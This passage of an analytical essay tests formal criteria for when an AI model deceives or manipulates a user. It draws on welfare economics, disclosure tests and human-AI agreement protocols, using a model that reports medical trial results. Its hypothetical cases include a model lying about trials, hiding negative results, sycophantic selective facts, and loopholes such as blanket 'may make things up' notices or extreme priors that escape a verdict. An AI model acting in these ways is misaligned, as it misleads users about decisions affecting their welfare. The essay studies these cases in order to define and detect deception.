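
Sobel's work is about lying and deception, but the next proposals come from work in economics on how to judge trades between people with different beliefs. Economists usually call a change an improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, in their own judgment. The even-money bet between the user and the model passes this test because each expects to gain from it.

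*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) uses a bet about a pillow to show why this is unsatisfactory. Joe thinks the pillow has a natural filling with probability 0.9, and Bob puts the probability at 0.1. They bet $100 on it, but they can find out who is right only by cutting the pillow open, and the winner must pay $50 for a new one. Each expects a profit of $35, but whoever wins, the bet only moves $100 from one to the other and destroys a good pillow.

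Under the criterion, a belief is reasonable if it is a weighted average of the beliefs that people actually hold. One outcome is *belief-neutral superior* to another if its expected total welfare is at least as high under every reasonable belief and strictly higher under at least one. Not betting is superior to betting here because, under any belief, the $100 cancels out of the total while the $50 reduces it.

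*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) proposes the *no-betting* criterion. A change passes if everyone it affects prefers it by their own beliefs, and if there is also some single belief, which nobody has to hold, under which they would all prefer it. In one of the paper's examples, Agnes thinks her start-up has a 90% chance of success and Barry thinks it has a 30% chance, but he still invests $1 million for half the profit. The deal passes because both would want it if both believed 90%. A bet between two people who disagree about next year's oil price does not pass, because no shared belief would let both expect to win.

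We can use these criteria to compare policies for reporting the trial. Assume that the model cares only about the user's welfare and that the user believes what it says. The reasonable priors then run from 0.2 to 0.8.

| Model's policy | Expected value to the user, with a prior of 0.8 | Expected value to the user, with a prior of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Report the trial truthfully | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Say nothing, or always report a positive trial | 0.4 | −1.4 |
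| Always report a negative trial | 0 | 0 |

Truthful reporting is better than silence or invented good news under both priors, and under every prior in between, because expected values are linear in the prior. It is therefore belief-neutral superior to those policies, and a switch to it passes the no-betting test. Although the user and the model disagree sharply about the treatment, inventing positive trials is harmful by either prior. When the trial was really negative, a false report of a positive one lowers the user's expected value by between 0.286 and 1.769, depending on the prior.

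Neither criterion classifies the opposite lie. Always reporting a negative trial is worse than honesty with a prior of 0.8 and better with a prior of 0.2. For a single false report of a negative trial, the expected harm changes sign at a prior of 0.4, well inside the reasonable range. Brunnermeier and colleagues describe a similar case in which Bob thinks the pillow is probably poisonous and removing it would be worth $100 to society. The bet is then harmful under Joe's belief and beneficial under Bob's, so the criterion does not rank it.

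Measuring accuracy instead of welfare still leaves the answer dependent on the prior. Compared with telling the truth about the positive trial, lying increases the user's expected surprise on learning whether the treatment works if the prior is above about 0.54, and reduces it if the prior is lower.

A smaller set of reasonable priors would produce a verdict. If the model's prior were 0.5, the lie would be harmful under every prior from 0.5 to 0.8. The criterion is therefore most lenient towards the models that disagree most with their users, and a developer could escape an adverse verdict by training a model with a more extreme prior. Brunnermeier and colleagues allow a planner to exclude beliefs that the planner knows to be wrong, but to exclude 0.2, somebody would have to settle the dispute about the treatment, and the criterion was chosen to avoid that. *Robust Social Planning* (2025)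 considers which belief to select when a planner fears that everyone's beliefs are distorted, but a definition that selected one would no longer be neutral.

Brunnermeier and colleagues also advise the planner not to intervene when the criterion gives no ranking. That default suits markets better than conversations, because applied to deception it would leave the lie uncorrected.

They did not design the criterion for a case like the treatment example. They say that it cannot judge one person's investment taken alone. It works for the pillow because what one bettor wins the other loses, but in the treatment example the whole gain or loss falls on the user, with nothing to offset it. They also set aside differences in priors to concentrate on errors in updating, and they assume the planner knows that some of the beliefs are distorted. Someone who thinks that 0.2 and 0.8 are both rational would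 reject that assumption. Gilboa and colleagues, by contrast, assume fully rational people. In a later paper, *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, Gilboa and Samuelson argue that the earlier definition may be too narrow for people who are not Bayesian, and many users are not.

The no-betting criterion is more promising as a test for manipulation. The politician who tested only whether a project's value was 1.5 gained from that test only because she and the bureaucrat had different priors, just as a bettor profits only from disagreement. Che and Kartik's adviser, by contrast, would gain from showing evidence even to someone with the same prior.

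This way of applying the criterion lets the bureaucrat's reaction change with the shared belief. The formal definition instead fixes what happens in each state, which makes sense for a bet with agreed terms. Suppose we fix the bureaucrat's estimates at 1.5 and 1.83 and assume that he wants his effort to match the project's value. Then a shared belief that makes a value of 1.5 slightly less likely than he thinks would lead both of them to prefer the test, so the test would meet the criterion. Anyone who applies the criterion to messages therefore has to choose between these readings, and the verdict on the politician depends on that choice.

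### What the listener would think if they knew

Carroll and colleagues thought manipulation probably has to be covert. This suggests a test in which we imagine telling the listener what the speaker believes and how the speaker chooses its messages. The message passes if the listener's credence would not change.

| What the model did | User's credence | User's credence after disclosure |
|---|---|---|
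| Truthfully reported a positive trial, as it reports every trial | 0.923 | 0.923 |
| Reported a negative trial, as it does whatever happened | 0.571 | 0.8 |
| Kept quiet about a negative trial, as it always does | 0.8 | 0.571 |

In the top row, the user learns that the model's probability is still 0.429 but attributes this to the model's prior, so they have no reason to change their own estimate. In the other rows, disclosure changes the user's mind, so the messages fail the test. The truthful but sycophantic chatbot also fails, because a trusting user who moved from 0.5 to 0.6 after one supportive fact would drop back to 0.57 on learning that the chatbot always looks for supportive facts.

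We could instead ask whether the listener would object. A user who learned about the false report of a negative trial would value the treatment they had given up at 0.769, so they would object even if the model explained that it had meant to protect them. But people's objections don't match deception very closely. Someone may resent a developer's profit on a sale even though the information they received was accurate and complete, or be glad that their friends lied about a surprise party. Asking about credences seems better for identifying deception, and asking about objections may be better for deciding whether it wronged anyone.

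Both versions can fail an honest report if disclosure makes the listener discount everything the model says. Suppose the user learns that the model expects the treatment to fail, and stops believing anything the model says on the subject. They go back to 0.8 after the honest report of a positive trial, just as they would after a lie, so the honest report fails the test. With such a user, a model could pass only by having no influence.

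We can repair this by assuming the user believes the disclosure and reasons from it correctly. A user who knows the model reports every trial truthfully has no reason to ignore its reports, whatever the model's view of the treatment. The test then measures what the model's policy does rather than how suspicious the user is.

The repaired test still has a loophole, because disclosing the policy cannot change the mind of a listener who already knows it. Suppose the model announces in advance that it will invent a positive result for half of all negative trials. When the user hears of a positive trial, they move to 0.848, and disclosure does not move them again. If the trial was in fact negative, the model has lied and left the user further from the truth about the trial than an honest report would have, but the message passes the test. A developer could even protect every lie with a notice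 that the model may make things up. A user who took the notice seriously and ignored the model would not be deceived, but their expected value by their own prior would be 0.4, compared with 0.5 under honest reports.

This test is better at finding hidden policies than at finding lies. Its practical advantage is that an investigator can discover a policy by showing a model many positive and negative trials and recording what it reports. The model's credence is harder to deal with. If the user suspects that the model's credence of 0.429 reflects unfavourable evidence, learning that figure should lower their own credence, and if they attribute the whole difference to evidence, they too will end at 0.429. The honest report then fails the test, which is the right verdict if the model was withholding such evidence but the wrong one if it just had a different prior. The same distinction made omissions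 hard to judge by the listener standard.

### Talking until the two sides agree

A developer might prefer to regulate the conversation instead of judging each message. In an *agreement protocol*, two sides exchange and revise estimates until the estimates are close. Aumann's theorem explains why this can work for honest Bayesians with a common prior, and more recent protocols are designed to work without one. These newer protocols come from learning theory and the study of how much communication a task requires, and were not proposed as definitions of deception.

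Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, considers people and AI systems that start with different priors. They tell each other what value they expect some quantity to have, and each message can rule out states that its recipient had thought possible. After each round, they check whether any common prior could have produced their current beliefs. Once there is one, they all adopt it and continue as in the older theory. For two agents and one quantity, the number of messages they need grows no faster than

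D + 1/(ε²δ²)

Here D is the number of states, ε is how close the final estimates must be, and δ is the allowed chance of failure. If ε and δ are both 0.1, the second term is 10,000.

The communication needed to reach agreement rises steeply with more agents or more quantities to agree on. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026), the bound for N agents and M quantities is proportional to MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²). Some problems need at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits of communication under any protocol. For agents with limited computing power, the bound on running time is exponential in D. These results assume that all agents know what the others could have observed, want to collaborate and report honestly. Nayebi uses this best case to show how hard agreement can be even without an adversary. The honesty assumption severely limits the results'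 use in defining deception, because a protocol that assumes honest reports cannot establish that the reports were honest.

The proof also requires that, while two agents disagree, one of them eventually receives a message that rules something out. That is true under a common prior, but in the treatment example the messages stop ruling anything out while the two sides' estimates are still 0.429 and 0.923. No common prior could have produced both figures, so the two sides keep disagreeing and the protocol never ends. They could agree to start again from a prior of 0.5 and both reach 0.75, but then each would have changed its estimate without learning anything about the treatment.

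*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the common prior with a record of outcomes. In its example, a doctor and a model discuss a new case every day. The model has learned from many more patients, but the doctor notices things that are hard to enter as data, such as how a patient reacts to touch. The two take turns stating a probability until their figures are within ε of each other, and then they learn what happened to the patient.

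Both sides must satisfy a condition called *conversation calibration*. On the days when the model says 0.7 in a certain round, just after the doctor has said 0.6, the predicted outcome must occur 70% of the time. The same must hold for every other round and pair of figures, and for the doctor's estimates too. If both sides meet the condition over enough days, they agree within 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of the days. Their final estimates are also more accurate than either side's first one, and the gain is larger for longer conversations.

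When ε and δ are both 0.1, the limit is 1,000 rounds. The limit falls to 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds, if the doctor and the model exchange recommended treatments instead of probabilities and ε measures how much worse each thinks the other's recommendation is. Collina and colleagues also give an efficient way to make any predictive model approximately calibrated in this sense, whoever it talks to. They have to assume that the person is calibrated too.

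Although this condition doesn't mention priors, it rules out lasting open disagreement. In our example, the user gives a 0.923 probability that the treatment works after both sides see a positive trial, and the model gives 0.429. If they give these same probabilities for many similar treatments with positive trials, at least one side is miscalibrated, because the share that works can't match both numbers. If 20% of all treatments of this kind work, then 43% of those with positive trials will work, and the user is the one who is wrong.

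A person who decides once about one treatment has no such record to learn from. Collina and colleagues' guarantee for single conversations covers only Bayesians who share a correct prior, so it does not apply to our user and model. Their work seems more relevant to a model that advises the same doctor every day, or to AI models that work together repeatedly. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) studies language models that exchange their beliefs about what to do, and identifies conversation calibration as the condition under which one model can rely on another's messages.

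### Agreement through a lie

A model and a user can end up agreeing even when the model has deceived the user. Suppose the model's prior is 0.308 instead of 0.2, so that a positive trial raises its probability to 0.571. If it falsely reports that the trial was negative, the user's probability also becomes 0.571. They agree exactly, whereas the truth would have left them 0.352 apart.

The user and the model can reach this agreement without a false statement if the model gives its honest estimate of 0.571 to a user who wrongly assumes that they both started at 0.8. Whether this is deception depends on whether the model knew about the user's mistake and relied on it, and an observer cannot tell that from the final estimates.

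Calibration doesn't rule out concealment either. Suppose 80% of treatments work and the model gives each one a 0.8 probability of working, whatever its trial showed. The model's estimates are perfectly calibrated and the user agrees immediately, but the user never hears about a negative trial that would have changed their decision. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* reports earlier findings that agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy without further assumptions about the information each side has. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) looks for conditions under which agreement pools information, again using calibration in place of Bayesian rationality.

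Collina and colleagues assume that both sides act in good faith. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) adapts the same kind of conversation to agents with different goals, which is closer to the case of a user whose adviser's developer profits from sales. In that case, an investigator could still use calibration to catch some forms of exaggeration. If 80% of treatments work and a model gives each a 92% chance of working, the investigator will eventually see that they work less often than the model predicts. The investigator would not need to know anyone's prior or see any trials, but would need results from many users, some of whom would already have acted on the model's advice.
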